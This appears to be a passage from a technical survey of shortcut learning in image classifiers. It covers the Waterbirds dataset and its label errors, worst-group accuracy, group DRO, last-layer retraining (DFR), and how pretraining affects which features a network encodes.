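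### Bird or background

The Waterbirds result is the most relevant to shortcuts, but the swap test doesn't show whether the three directions encode the bird, the background or a mixture of the two. The retrained head doesn't show this either, since it could be using a feature the original head didn't use, or more of the same feature.

The accuracy doesn't help either. Morwani and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each group, such as waterbirds on land, and then averaged the results, weighting each group by its share of the training set. About 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background, so a head that used only the background could score about 95% by this measure. The actual 90.29% is compatible with heavy reliance on the background. The accuracy of each group would have been much more informative, but the paper gives only the weighted average, even though calculating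 it required the group accuracies.

The average can also hide problems in the swap test. The mixture's label differed from x's in 6.78% of cases. If x were labelled a waterbird in all of these cases, close to 30% of the waterbird labels would have changed.

*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) uses nearly the same setting and does measure worst-group accuracy. It fits linear classifiers to frozen Waterbirds features from three backbones, including an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. It reports that training a linear classifier with SGD can produce drastically different solutions that differ in worst-group accuracy. A subspace that explains one classifier may therefore not explain another trained on the same features.

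To find out what a subspace carries, one needs labels for the background as well as for the bird. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, use both to divide the feature space. Simply finding the direction that best predicts the background doesn't work, because birds and backgrounds go together in the data, and that direction will include some information about the bird. Their method deals with this in several steps:

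1. Fit two linear classifiers to the features at the same time, one for the bird and one for the background, while keeping their directions at right angles.
2. Remove the bird direction from the features and fit both again. Repeat until no bird direction is left that passes the test in step 4.
3. Take the background direction found at that point, remove it from the original features, and start again to find the next one.
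4. Accept a background direction only if it predicts the background better than always guessing the commoner one, and predicts the background better than it predicts the bird. The test for bird directions is the same with the roles reversed.

Holstege and colleagues applied this method to a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds. They removed the background subspace and trained a new linear classifier, which had higher worst-group accuracy than classifiers trained after earlier removal methods, especially when the spurious correlation was strong. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced its predictions mostly highlighted the bird. The method assumes that the background and bird subspaces are orthogonal, which may not be true of a given network.

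Comparing such subspaces with P would show what the classifier head in Morwani and colleagues' paper relies on. If the three directions lay mostly in the background subspace, the head would be using a shortcut. Neither paper makes this comparison.

### What remains after removing the subspace

The retraining condition is meant to show that the head did not use other useful features. But a model can meet all three conditions when only one useful feature exists.

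Suppose two of the inputs are copies of the same number s, so every example is (s, s), and the label is the sign of s. Let the head compute 2x₁ + x₂, so that P projects onto (2, 1). The projection of (s, s) is (1.2s, 0.6s), which leaves a remainder of (−0.2s, 0.4s). A swap replaces only this remainder, which doesn't affect the head's output, so the predicted label is always that of the first example. But the remainder still determines s, so a new model trained on it will be just as accurate. With many more inputs of this kind, k = 1 would count as small, and the head would pass the test even though it uses every feature. If the head weighted the two copies equally, the remainder would be zero and the retraining condition would fail.

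The theorem assumes independent coordinates, which rules out repetition, but real features probably contain a lot of it. The 2022 paper *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* proposes this repetition as a cause of simplicity bias. Its feature replication hypothesis is that networks represent simple features many times over, so the last layer relies on them too heavily.

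Nanda and colleagues measured the repetition directly. They trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on a random 20% of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's 2,048 features, and its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier trained on all of them. They could keep 90% of the original accuracy after dropping a random 90% of the features for recognising pet breeds, but only 20% for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. Removing the few directions that one head uses most is more targeted than dropping features at random, but in such a repetitive feature space it's not surprising that a new head does well without them.

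The original and retrained heads share fewer of their mistakes than two heads trained independently on all the features. Morwani and colleagues measure this with *mistake diversity*, the percentage of the more accurate head's mistakes that the other head does not make. On Waterbirds, it was 2.9% for the independently trained heads and 14.5% for the original and retrained heads. The corresponding figures were 6.6% and 11.4% on Imagenette, 3.9% and 21.2% on binary Imagenette, and 7.0% and 12.3% on ImageNet.

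The retrained heads clearly differ more than the independent ones, but by less than the theory predicts. If features were independent within each class, as the theorem assumes, so would be the outputs of the original and retrained heads. The retrained head is wrong on about 28% of Imagenette images, so it would repeat roughly 28% of the original head's mistakes, but it repeats about 89% of them. Some of this overlap will come from images that are hard for any classifier, but the two heads still seem to use much of the same evidence.

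There is some evidence that the retrained heads use more complex rules. Morwani and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each head's decision boundary in the plane of its two strongest directions. On Waterbirds, the linear fit was 97.3% accurate for the original head and 93.2% for the retrained one. On binary Imagenette, the difference was less than one percentage point.

### Averaging the two heads

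Morwani and colleagues turn the retraining condition into a method for building ensembles, called *OrthoP*. It trains one head, removes the subspace that head uses, trains a second head on what is left, and takes a weighted average of the two heads' logits. They tested it by adding increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the backbone's features. The OrthoP ensemble kept much more of its accuracy than an ensemble of two independently trained heads. It did about as well as Evading-SB, an earlier method that trains a set of models whose input gradients point in different directions.

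Averaging the two heads does reduce the effect of noise, but it would do so even if both used the same feature, provided they read it from separate directions. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction affects the subspace and its complement independently. If the heads rely on separate directions and are equally affected by the noise, averaging them shrinks the random error by a factor of √2, or about 29%. Averaging removes none of the noise if they rely on the same direction, because both heads then receive the same noise.

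Moving a waterbird onto land is different because it changes every copy of the background information at once, both in the subspace and in its complement. If both heads of an OrthoP ensemble use the background, the ensemble would fail as a single head does. Measuring the ensemble's accuracy on waterbirds on land would have tested this, but the Waterbirds experiment used only Gaussian noise.

### Later work on the theory

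Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop the assumption that a straight boundary can separate the classes. They study networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. Early in training, such a network's outputs are close to zero, so every example pulls on the weights with the same force and the hidden units don't affect one another. How fast a unit grows then depends only on its direction v, through

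G(v) = (y₁ max(0, v·x₁) + … + yₙ max(0, v·xₙ)) / 2n,

where x₁ to xₙ are now whole training examples, and each label y is +1 or −1. Units turn towards the directions where G is largest in size, and those that arrive there outgrow the others so quickly that the rest soon contribute almost nothing. These directions depend on the data and not on the number of units, so a wider network doesn't use more of them.

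This explains why a network might start out using only a few directions on almost any dataset, which supports the small-rank condition. It doesn't support the retraining condition, because it doesn't show that the remaining directions contain useful evidence.

Tsoy and Konstantinov find that the bias grows stronger late in training on XOR-like data, which no straight boundary can separate. Part of their proof relies on an assumption about how a four-unit network converges, which they checked by experiment. They suggest that networks trained to very low error may be harder to adapt to new tasks, and their tests on MNIST-CIFAR support this.

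*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) uses artificial data with a linear feature along one direction and a non-linear feature in a separate plane, where the two classes lie at different distances from the centre. When the linear feature's direction was poorly aligned with those the network's architecture favours, the network learned the non-linear feature, even though the linear one is simpler. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues holds however the data is rotated, because a fully connected network with random starting weights has no preferred directions. The 2024 result suggests that their conclusion may not carry over to architectures with preferred directions.

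*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists low-dimensional projections among older measures of simplicity bias that depend on carefully controlled datasets and on model performance, and proposes a measure based on frequency instead. The dependence on performance limits the swap test because the retraining condition compares only the accuracies of two models, not the features they use.

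## The Waterbirds test of reliance on backgrounds

The swap test could not show whether the Waterbirds heads used the bird or the background. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset to test which of the two a classifier uses. Each image has a bird label and a background label, which usually agree in the training images but agree only half the time in the test images.

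### Building the dataset

The birds come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with a mask that outlines the bird in each photograph. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses and gulls) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scenes. The water scenes show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes show a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

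In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. In the test set, and in the validation set used to choose training settings, half of each class is on land and half on water.

The 2019 paper reports 4,795 training images, 56 of which show waterbirds on land. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) lists the sizes of all the test groups and of the two matched training groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Subtracting the matched groups and the 56 waterbirds on land from the training total leaves 184 landbirds on water.

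| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

The counts fit the design, since 184 of 3,682 landbirds and 56 of 1,113 waterbirds are both 5.0%.

### What a background-only rule would score

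A classifier that labels every water scene "waterbird" and every land scene "landbird" would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. On the test set, it would score 100% on the two groups where bird and background match and 0% on the two where they don't, for 50% overall.

Sagawa and colleagues do not report this overall test accuracy. They use the same average as Morwani and colleagues, which weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. This *training-weighted average accuracy* is

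0.730a₁ + 0.038a₂ + 0.012a₃ + 0.220a₄,

where a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies of the four groups in the order of the table. It estimates how well the classifier would do on new images with the same correlation as the training set, and the background-only rule scores 95.0% on it. If a classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 100% to 0%, this average would fall by only 1.2 points.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies, so high accuracy on a large group cannot offset low accuracy on a small one. It is 100% for a perfect bird recogniser and 0% for the background-only rule. But it is also 0% for a rule that always answers "landbird", which ignores the background. The four group accuracies distinguish the two rules. The background-only rule scores 100% on landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and 0% on the other two groups. The rule that always answers "landbird"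 scores 100% on both landbird groups and 0% on both waterbird groups.

### Standard training

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The model classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, was 97.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

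Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reports accuracy on all four groups for the same type of network, averaged over three runs. Accuracy was 99.7% for landbirds on land, 86.0% for landbirds on water, 95.9% for waterbirds on water, and 74.1% for waterbirds on land. Both classes had lower accuracy on mismatched backgrounds, as one would expect if the network uses the background. But accuracy on the mismatched groups was still far above 0%, so the network also uses the bird.

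The two worst-group figures, 60.0% and 74.1%, differ by much more than the sampling error, which is about two points for a group of 642 images. The training procedures differed in several ways; for example, Alavi randomly cropped and flipped the training images, but Sagawa and colleagues did not. A worst-group score therefore depends on how the network was trained as much as on the dataset.

### Minimising the error of the worst group

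In standard training, the 95% of images with a matching background dominate the average loss. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, instead minimises

max(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄),

where E₁ to E₄ are the average training losses of the four groups. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of these four numbers, so it cannot exceed the largest. Lowering the maximum therefore guards against every possible change in the groups' proportions.

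The algorithm gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, it draws examples from one group and multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size. It then rescales the weights and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight, so training shifts towards the group with the highest loss. For example, if η is 0.01 and a group's loss stays at 2, 100 updates to its weight multiply it by e², or about 7.4, not counting the rescaling. With a loss of 0.1, they multiply it by about 1.1.

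Group DRO needs a background label for every training image, but not for test images. Upweighting, a simpler alternative, also uses these labels but samples all four groups equally often throughout training. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the settings of each method, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for standard training, 88.0% for upweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell in the same order, from 97.0% to 95.1% to 93.5%.

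### Regularisation and model size

Group DRO worked well only when the network did not fit the training set perfectly. To prevent a perfect fit, Sagawa and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.0001 to 1.0 and, in a separate test, stopped training after one epoch (one pass through the training images). The table gives test accuracies in percent.

| Training | Standard, average | Standard, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
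|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, 300 epochs | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight decay | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One epoch | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

A network that fits every training image has a loss near zero in all four groups, so group DRO has little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform similarly in this situation. This holds for their CelebA results, where both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, but on Waterbirds group DRO's was 17 points higher.

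When strong weight decay prevents a perfect fit, the errors under standard training fall in the small groups. Accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% under group DRO. This is further evidence against Truong and Truong's idea that weight decay makes a network stop relying on a shortcut, although Sagawa and colleagues also lowered the learning rate when they raised weight decay.

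After one epoch, the network was close to classifying by background alone, with a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, although its average accuracy was 93.8%. This fits the finding of Qiu and colleagues that networks learn the spurious feature first.

Even with strong weight decay, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, the best value they found, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and 0.03 for the largest (landbirds on land), so training puts more weight on the smallest group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

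*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that enlarging a network well beyond the size needed to fit the training set can raise its error on minority groups even as its average test error falls. The paper's theoretical analysis of linear models suggests that such large models tend to learn solutions that require memorising fewer examples. In Waterbirds, a network that uses the background has to memorise only 240 exceptions, while one that uses the bird could have to memorise more if many birds are hard to recognise.

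For these large networks, upweighting the minority failed, but discarding images from the majority worked. Upweighting had done well in the 2019 experiments, but those experiments used tuned weight decay and early stopping. Discarding images loses a lot of training data, since cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 images would leave 224, less than 5% of the training set.

### Changing only the background

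Comparing groups is an indirect test because the groups contain different photographs of birds. Alavi also tested the networks more directly, by keeping each test bird's pixels and replacing everything else with a new, randomly chosen land or water scene from Places. The last column of the table gives the percentage of predictions that changed. Group names give the bird type first and the background second, so "land/water" means landbirds on water.

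| Training | Land/land | Land/water | Water/land | Water/water | Weighted average | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.7 | 86.0 | 74.1 | 95.9 | 98.0 | 13.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 97.2 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 94.1 | 95.8 | 12.9 |
| Group DRO | 97.8 | 88.0 | 86.4 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 9.6 |
| Random backgrounds | 99.1 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 97.9 | 1.5 |

Just Train Twice trains a second network with extra weight on the images that a first one misclassified. This improved accuracy on waterbirds on land by almost seven points, but changing the background still changed the second network's predictions about as often as before. The network also made more errors in the other three groups. Group DRO reduced these prediction changes by only about a quarter. A higher worst-group score is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped using the background.

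The network in the last row trained on images whose backgrounds Alavi had replaced at random, with a penalty for changing its output when the background changed. Its output depended very little on the background. The other rows probably understate the effect of switching between land and water, because about half of the replacements kept the same type of scene.

Alavi also built a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a watermark that agrees with the label in 90% of training images. Every test bird appears in all four combinations of background and watermark, so differences in accuracy cannot come from differences between birds. Under standard training, accuracy was 99.6% when both cues agreed with the bird, 91.9% when only the background disagreed and 97.3% when only the watermark disagreed. When both disagreed, accuracy was 66.5%, a loss of 33 points, compared with 8 points for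 the background alone and 2 for the watermark alone.

A simple voting model shows how this can happen. Suppose a bird's appearance gives 12 points to the correct class, the background gives 15 points to the class it suggests, and the watermark gives 10. If only the background is wrong, the correct class still wins by 12 + 10 − 15 = 7. If both cues are wrong, it loses by 13. If the network stops using the watermark, the correct class loses 15 to 12 when the background is wrong. In the experiment, randomising only the watermark during training likewise lowered accuracy on birds with the wrong background from 91.9% to 86.2%. A shortcut that favours the correct class can therefore partly hide a network's reliance on another shortcut.

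In a complementary test, Alavi replaced each bird with one of the other class but kept the background and watermark, which both suggested the old class. The standard network classified the new bird correctly only 58.8% of the time. Training with both cues randomised raised this to 97.0%. The next section covers another control, which shows the bird with no background.

### Other reasons for a low score

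The best comparison is between scores on the same class of bird against different backgrounds. Alavi's standard network scored 22 points lower on waterbirds on land than on waterbirds on water, and the rarity of waterbirds as a class cannot explain that difference. A network can score badly on a small group because it has seen few examples of it, but a network that used only the bird would also learn to recognise waterbirds on land from the 1,057 waterbirds on water.

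Waterbirds are also harder for these networks to classify than landbirds, whatever the background. The network trained with random backgrounds scored about 94% on waterbirds and 99% on landbirds on every background. A network that hardly uses the background can therefore have a worst-group score of 94%, so the six points between that and 100% should not count as evidence of a shortcut.

Pasting leaves unnatural edges, and an imprecise mask may leave a rim of the original scene around the bird. These artefacts occur in all four groups, so they could explain a gap between groups only if they affected recognition more on one background than on the other. For example, a rim of sea around a gull would stand out more against forest than against water. However, the network trained with random backgrounds did equally well with waterbirds on land and on water, so the edges do not make waterbirds on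 land inherently hard to recognise.

Alavi found that some of the labels are wrong because the original script searches for words such as "tern" anywhere in a species name. "Western" contains "tern", so the script labels the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, both landbirds, as waterbirds.

The error probably affects a third species. Waterbirds has 2,663 images labelled as waterbirds across its three parts, and Alavi's corrected version has 2,483, which is 180 fewer. CUB has only about 59 photographs per species, so two species would account for only about 120 of those images. The third may be the Eastern Towhee, another landbird in CUB with "tern" in its name. If so, nearly 7% of the birds labelled as waterbirds are landbirds.

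*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) repeats the mistake in a species table that lists the meadowlark and the pewee under "water".

Wrong labels can also increase a network's reliance on a shortcut, because they make the bird less predictive of the label. Alavi trained networks on images with random backgrounds but left the watermark intact. The network's prediction matched a swapped-in bird 90.0% of the time when all the training birds matched their labels, but only 17.7% of the time when 5% of the training images contained a bird of the wrong class. The species errors in Waterbirds are probably less harmful, because they are the same in the training and test sets, and a network can learn that a meadowlark is labeled as a waterbird.

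### Training without mismatched groups

The 240 mismatched images are the only evidence in the training set that the bird matters more than the background. Pal and colleagues removed them, leaving 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. They kept all four groups in the test set.

Without those images, the labels fit "classify the bird" and "classify the scene" equally well. Alavi proves a simple version of this for a model with one core and one spurious feature. The two readings give opposite answers for a mismatched image, such as a gull in a forest. Any classifier's accuracies on such images under the two readings therefore add up to 100%, so no method can do well under both. Doing well on the test set requires assuming which feature is the shortcut.

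Pal and colleagues assume that the shortcut is the feature that correlates most strongly with the label. Their method, SITAR, uses an autoencoder to compress each image into a short list of numbers, ideally with a separate number for each property of the image. It measures how strongly each number correlates with the label and adds random noise to that number in proportion. The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy list and give nearly the same output for the noisy and clean versions, which discourages it from relying on the noisiest numbers. The risk is that the bird itself may correlate with the label as strongly as the shortcut does, in which case the method discourages using the bird too.

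The comparison included SITAR, standard training, Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and Chroma-VAE. Learning from Failure gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network performs poorly on. Chroma-VAE tries to confine the shortcut to one part of a compressed representation and classifies images from the rest. The averages below are not weighted by each group's share of the training set, and the last three rows are calculated from the test counts.

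| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.8 | 23.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.3 | 18.8 |
| Learning from Failure | 57.8 | 22.2 |
| Chroma-VAE | 70.5 | 11.2 |
| SITAR | 57.1 | 31.0 |
| Background only | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Always "landbird" | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Tossing a coin | 50.0 | 50.0 |

SITAR has the best worst-group accuracy of the five trained methods, but it is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure both depend on finding training images that contradict the shortcut, and this training set has none. Chroma-VAE has the highest average accuracy of the five, but always answering "landbird" would score higher.

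The missing groups may not be the only reason for these low scores. Pal and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, and SITAR learned its representation from those pixels instead of starting from a pretrained network. This may have kept it from learning to recognise the birds, as with the ResNet-50 that Qiu and colleagues trained from random weights.

SITAR reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% with a pretrained ResNet-50. Pal and colleagues take this to confirm that the difficulty comes from separating the features at the pixel level, not from their training objective. But that experiment used the standard training set, so it also restored the 240 mismatched images. Training the pretrained network on the matched groups alone would show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

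## Retraining only the last layer to see what a network has learned

A classifier can score badly on waterbirds on land because its backbone produces features that encode the bird poorly, or because its head gives the background too much weight even though the features encode the bird well. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show which is the cause. To find out, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept the backbone of a trained network and replaced only its head in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

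### Deep Feature Reweighting

Their method, *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way on data with a spurious correlation.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small set of images in which all groups are equally large, so that the background says nothing about the label.
4. Compute the frozen network's features for these images and fit a new linear classifier to them.

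The retrained last layer can only reweight the features the backbone provides. If it correctly classifies waterbirds on land, those features must encode the bird in a form that a linear classifier can use.

For Waterbirds, the balanced images come from the validation set, which has 133 waterbirds on each background. Taking 133 images from each of the four groups gives 532, which is few for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. The fit therefore penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. Without this penalty, worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues also fit the last layer ten times, each time with a different random draw from the larger groups, and average the weights.

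They ran the same test on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. Only about 1% of the training images show blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent before and after refitting the head.

| Backbone (ResNet-50) | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the dataset | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
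| Same, but without the minority groups | 31.9 | 89.9 | 21.7 | 89.0 |
| Trained on the dataset from random weights | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

In the first row, DFR does about as well as group DRO, which scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about four points on both datasets.

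The comparison with group DRO slightly favours DFR, because DFR trains its last layer on validation images that group DRO uses only for choosing settings. Those images are valuable training data, since fine-tuning a whole ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the balanced validation images alone gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

The backbone in the second row was trained on the dataset without any images of birds on the wrong background or blond men. The new head was then fitted to a balanced part of the training set that included them. When the backbone had already trained on those images, refitting the head on them gave only 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 89.0%. A network can fit its few minority images so closely that their features no longer resemble those of new images from the same group. A head fitted to those features learns the wrong weights, so Kirichenko and colleagues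 recommend using held-out images.

Refitting also helps explain why published worst-group scores for standard training vary so much. Across eight combinations of training settings on Waterbirds, the original heads scored between 24.1% (in a run with ten times the usual weight decay) and 76.5%, but the refitted heads scored between 88.0% and 93.1%. Most of the variation therefore came from how the original heads weighted the features.

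Kirichenko and colleagues also measured how much refitting reduces reliance on the background. They used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. They fitted two heads on the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, one to ordinary photographs and the other to objects pasted onto random backgrounds. When they replaced the backgrounds of test images, the prediction changed 12.5% of the time with the first head and 7.6% with the second, a reduction of about 40%.

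### Birds without backgrounds

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the background instead of retraining the last layer. They trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, and on birds against plain grey. They then tested each network on full images and on birds against grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which for the grey images is the lower of the two class accuracies.

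| Training images | Full test images (%) | Birds on grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

All four networks recognise birds on grey backgrounds about equally well with their original heads. This shows that the networks encode the bird and that the heads also use it, giving the right answer when no background contradicts it.

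A network's logit for a full image was close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone. This fits the voting model described earlier, in which the background can outweigh the bird.

The last row shows that a network can do badly on mismatched birds without learning the shortcut from Waterbirds. The network trained on grey images could not have learned from this dataset that water goes with waterbirds, but its worst-group score on full images was only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained with the 95% correlation. It may have kept associations between birds and scenery from ImageNet, or the unfamiliar clutter may have lowered its accuracy.

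Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training the network to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. With a 95% correlation between the two, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on full images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. These figures are close to those for the original task, so a spurious bird lowers the accuracy of these pretrained networks almost as much as a spurious background does, even though Hermann and colleagues found the background more available than the bird.

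### Decoding the harder half of a stacked image

The networks in those tests had been trained on many bird images from ImageNet before they were trained on Waterbirds. To study feature learning without this advantage, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20s from random weights on Dominoes data, stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The spurious feature is the top half, a handwritten zero or one. The bottom half determines the label and comes from one of three pairs of classes: sevens and nines, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks.

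Blacking out the top half is a poor test here because an empty half has few white pixels, so a network may treat it as the digit 1. Kirichenko and colleagues instead fitted a new linear classifier to the last-layer features, using images whose two halves were unrelated.

For all three pairs, when the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the new classifier was nearly as accurate as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. When the digit always matched the label, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, but the new classifier still did well on the digits and the clothes.

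A network can score well after refitting even if it didn't learn the feature from these images, because features learned for one task often help with another. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves only and then refitted their last layers on the full task. Although these networks had seen no sevens, coats or cars before refitting, they reached accuracies of 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles.

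In the 95% and 99% cases, the networks trained on full images beat this control on all three pairs. With a perfect match, they clearly beat it only on the digits, where they scored 99%. They did about as well as the control on clothes and vehicles, so there is no sign that they had learned anything specific about the bottom half of those images.

A test with coloured digits gave similar results. The task had five classes, each with its own usual colour. At a 95% correlation between colour and class, refitting raised a small network's worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. At 100%, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%. This experiment had no transfer control, so some of the 77.3% may come from features that would have helped with any digit task.

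### How much comes from pretraining

In the last row of the DFR table, a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% once it had a suitable head. Training on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%. Results on Waterbirds therefore call for caution, because most of the bird features the refitted network uses come from ImageNet.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, studied the backbone's role more widely by training 78 models on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. The best results came from ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on the standard version. After standard training on each dataset and refitting of the last layer, its worst-group accuracy was 97.2% on Waterbirds, up from 88.9% before refitting, and 92.2% on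 CelebA.

With a refitted head, a ConvNeXt Large pretrained only on ImageNet-22k reached 94.0% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterward. This is unsurprising because many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also ImageNet-22k classes. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

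CelebA is better for this purpose because training on it improved the features of every model tested. Even so, a large pretrained network that had never trained on CelebA reached 88.3%.

They also refit the last layer to find out what group DRO changes. With a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, standard training scored 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. Refitting changed these scores to 91.1% and 90.0%. On most datasets, refitting didn't improve the best group DRO networks, so their last layers were already close to the best available for their features. Group DRO's advantage therefore comes mainly from the last layer.

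The backbones also encode the background. A linear classifier fitted to the features of a normally trained ResNet-50 identified the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%, roughly the same as for the bird. Training on Waterbirds did not make the background consistently easier or harder to identify from the features.

Retraining the last layer often brought little improvement on a set of chest X-rays where the task was to detect a collapsed lung. Most of the patients who had a collapsed lung also had a chest drain. Izmailov and colleagues take the small improvement to mean that the original last layer already weighted the features well.

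### What remains of the claim that networks learn only the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues found that networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. Kirichenko and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, because the earlier tests measured which features a network relied on, not which ones it encoded. A network can encode the bird in an image well and still classify the image by its background.

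This resolves the conflict for networks whose heads give the complex feature too little weight. The swap tests of Morwani and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since new heads could classify accurately from the directions that the original heads hardly used.

How well a network encodes the complex feature also depends on how reliably the simple one predicts the label. On Dominoes, networks encoded the bottom half well when the top half didn't match the label in just 1% of images. When the top half always matched and was much easier to learn, as with digits above vehicles, the refitted last layer predicted the bottom half barely better than chance. The simple feature also always matched the label in most of Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, so the strong claim, that the network fails even to encode the complex feature, holds in the case closest to the one they studied.

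Pretraining explains much of the remaining difference on Waterbirds. The ResNet-50 trained from random weights scored 53.9% after refitting, barely better than chance. Waterbirds is a small dataset, so the low score may be due more to a shortage of data than to a preference for simple features.

But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because a network trained on CelebA from random weights went from 39.8% to 85.0%. That network must have encoded hair colour without ImageNet pretraining. It is less clear how much of that encoding came from training. Blond hair differs from other hair partly in brightness and colour, which even an untrained network might pass on, and Kirichenko and colleagues did not test whether it does.

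### When standard training damages the core feature

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that refitting works only when the core feature predicts the training labels more reliably than the spurious one does. In their model, the label is a core signal plus noise of variance C. During training, the spurious feature is the label plus noise of variance S. At test time, it is only noise. The linear predictor with the lowest training error is

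α × (core signal) + (1 − α) × (spurious feature), where α = S / (C + S).

The less noisy feature gets more weight. Suppose the backbone passes on only this mixture, so that a new head can do no more than rescale it. To restore the core signal to full strength, the head must divide by α. This multiplies the spurious noise by (1 − α)/α, which equals C/S, and adds (C/S)² × S = C²/S to the unavoidable error C. The total is

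C × (1 + C/S).

If C is 1 and S is 4, the error is 25% above the minimum. If C is 4 and S is 1, it is five times the minimum, although the head could reduce it somewhat by rescaling less. Ye and colleagues prove that when C is smaller than S, the error of a two-layer linear network with many features is also at most 1 + C/S times the minimum after long training. When C is larger, they prove a lower limit on the error that can be well above the minimum.

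They tested this on Waterbirds by flipping up to 10% of the labels in both the training images and the images used for refitting, while keeping the test labels correct. The background still disagreed with the label 5% of the time. They defined groups by background alone, so their worst-group figures are not comparable with those above.

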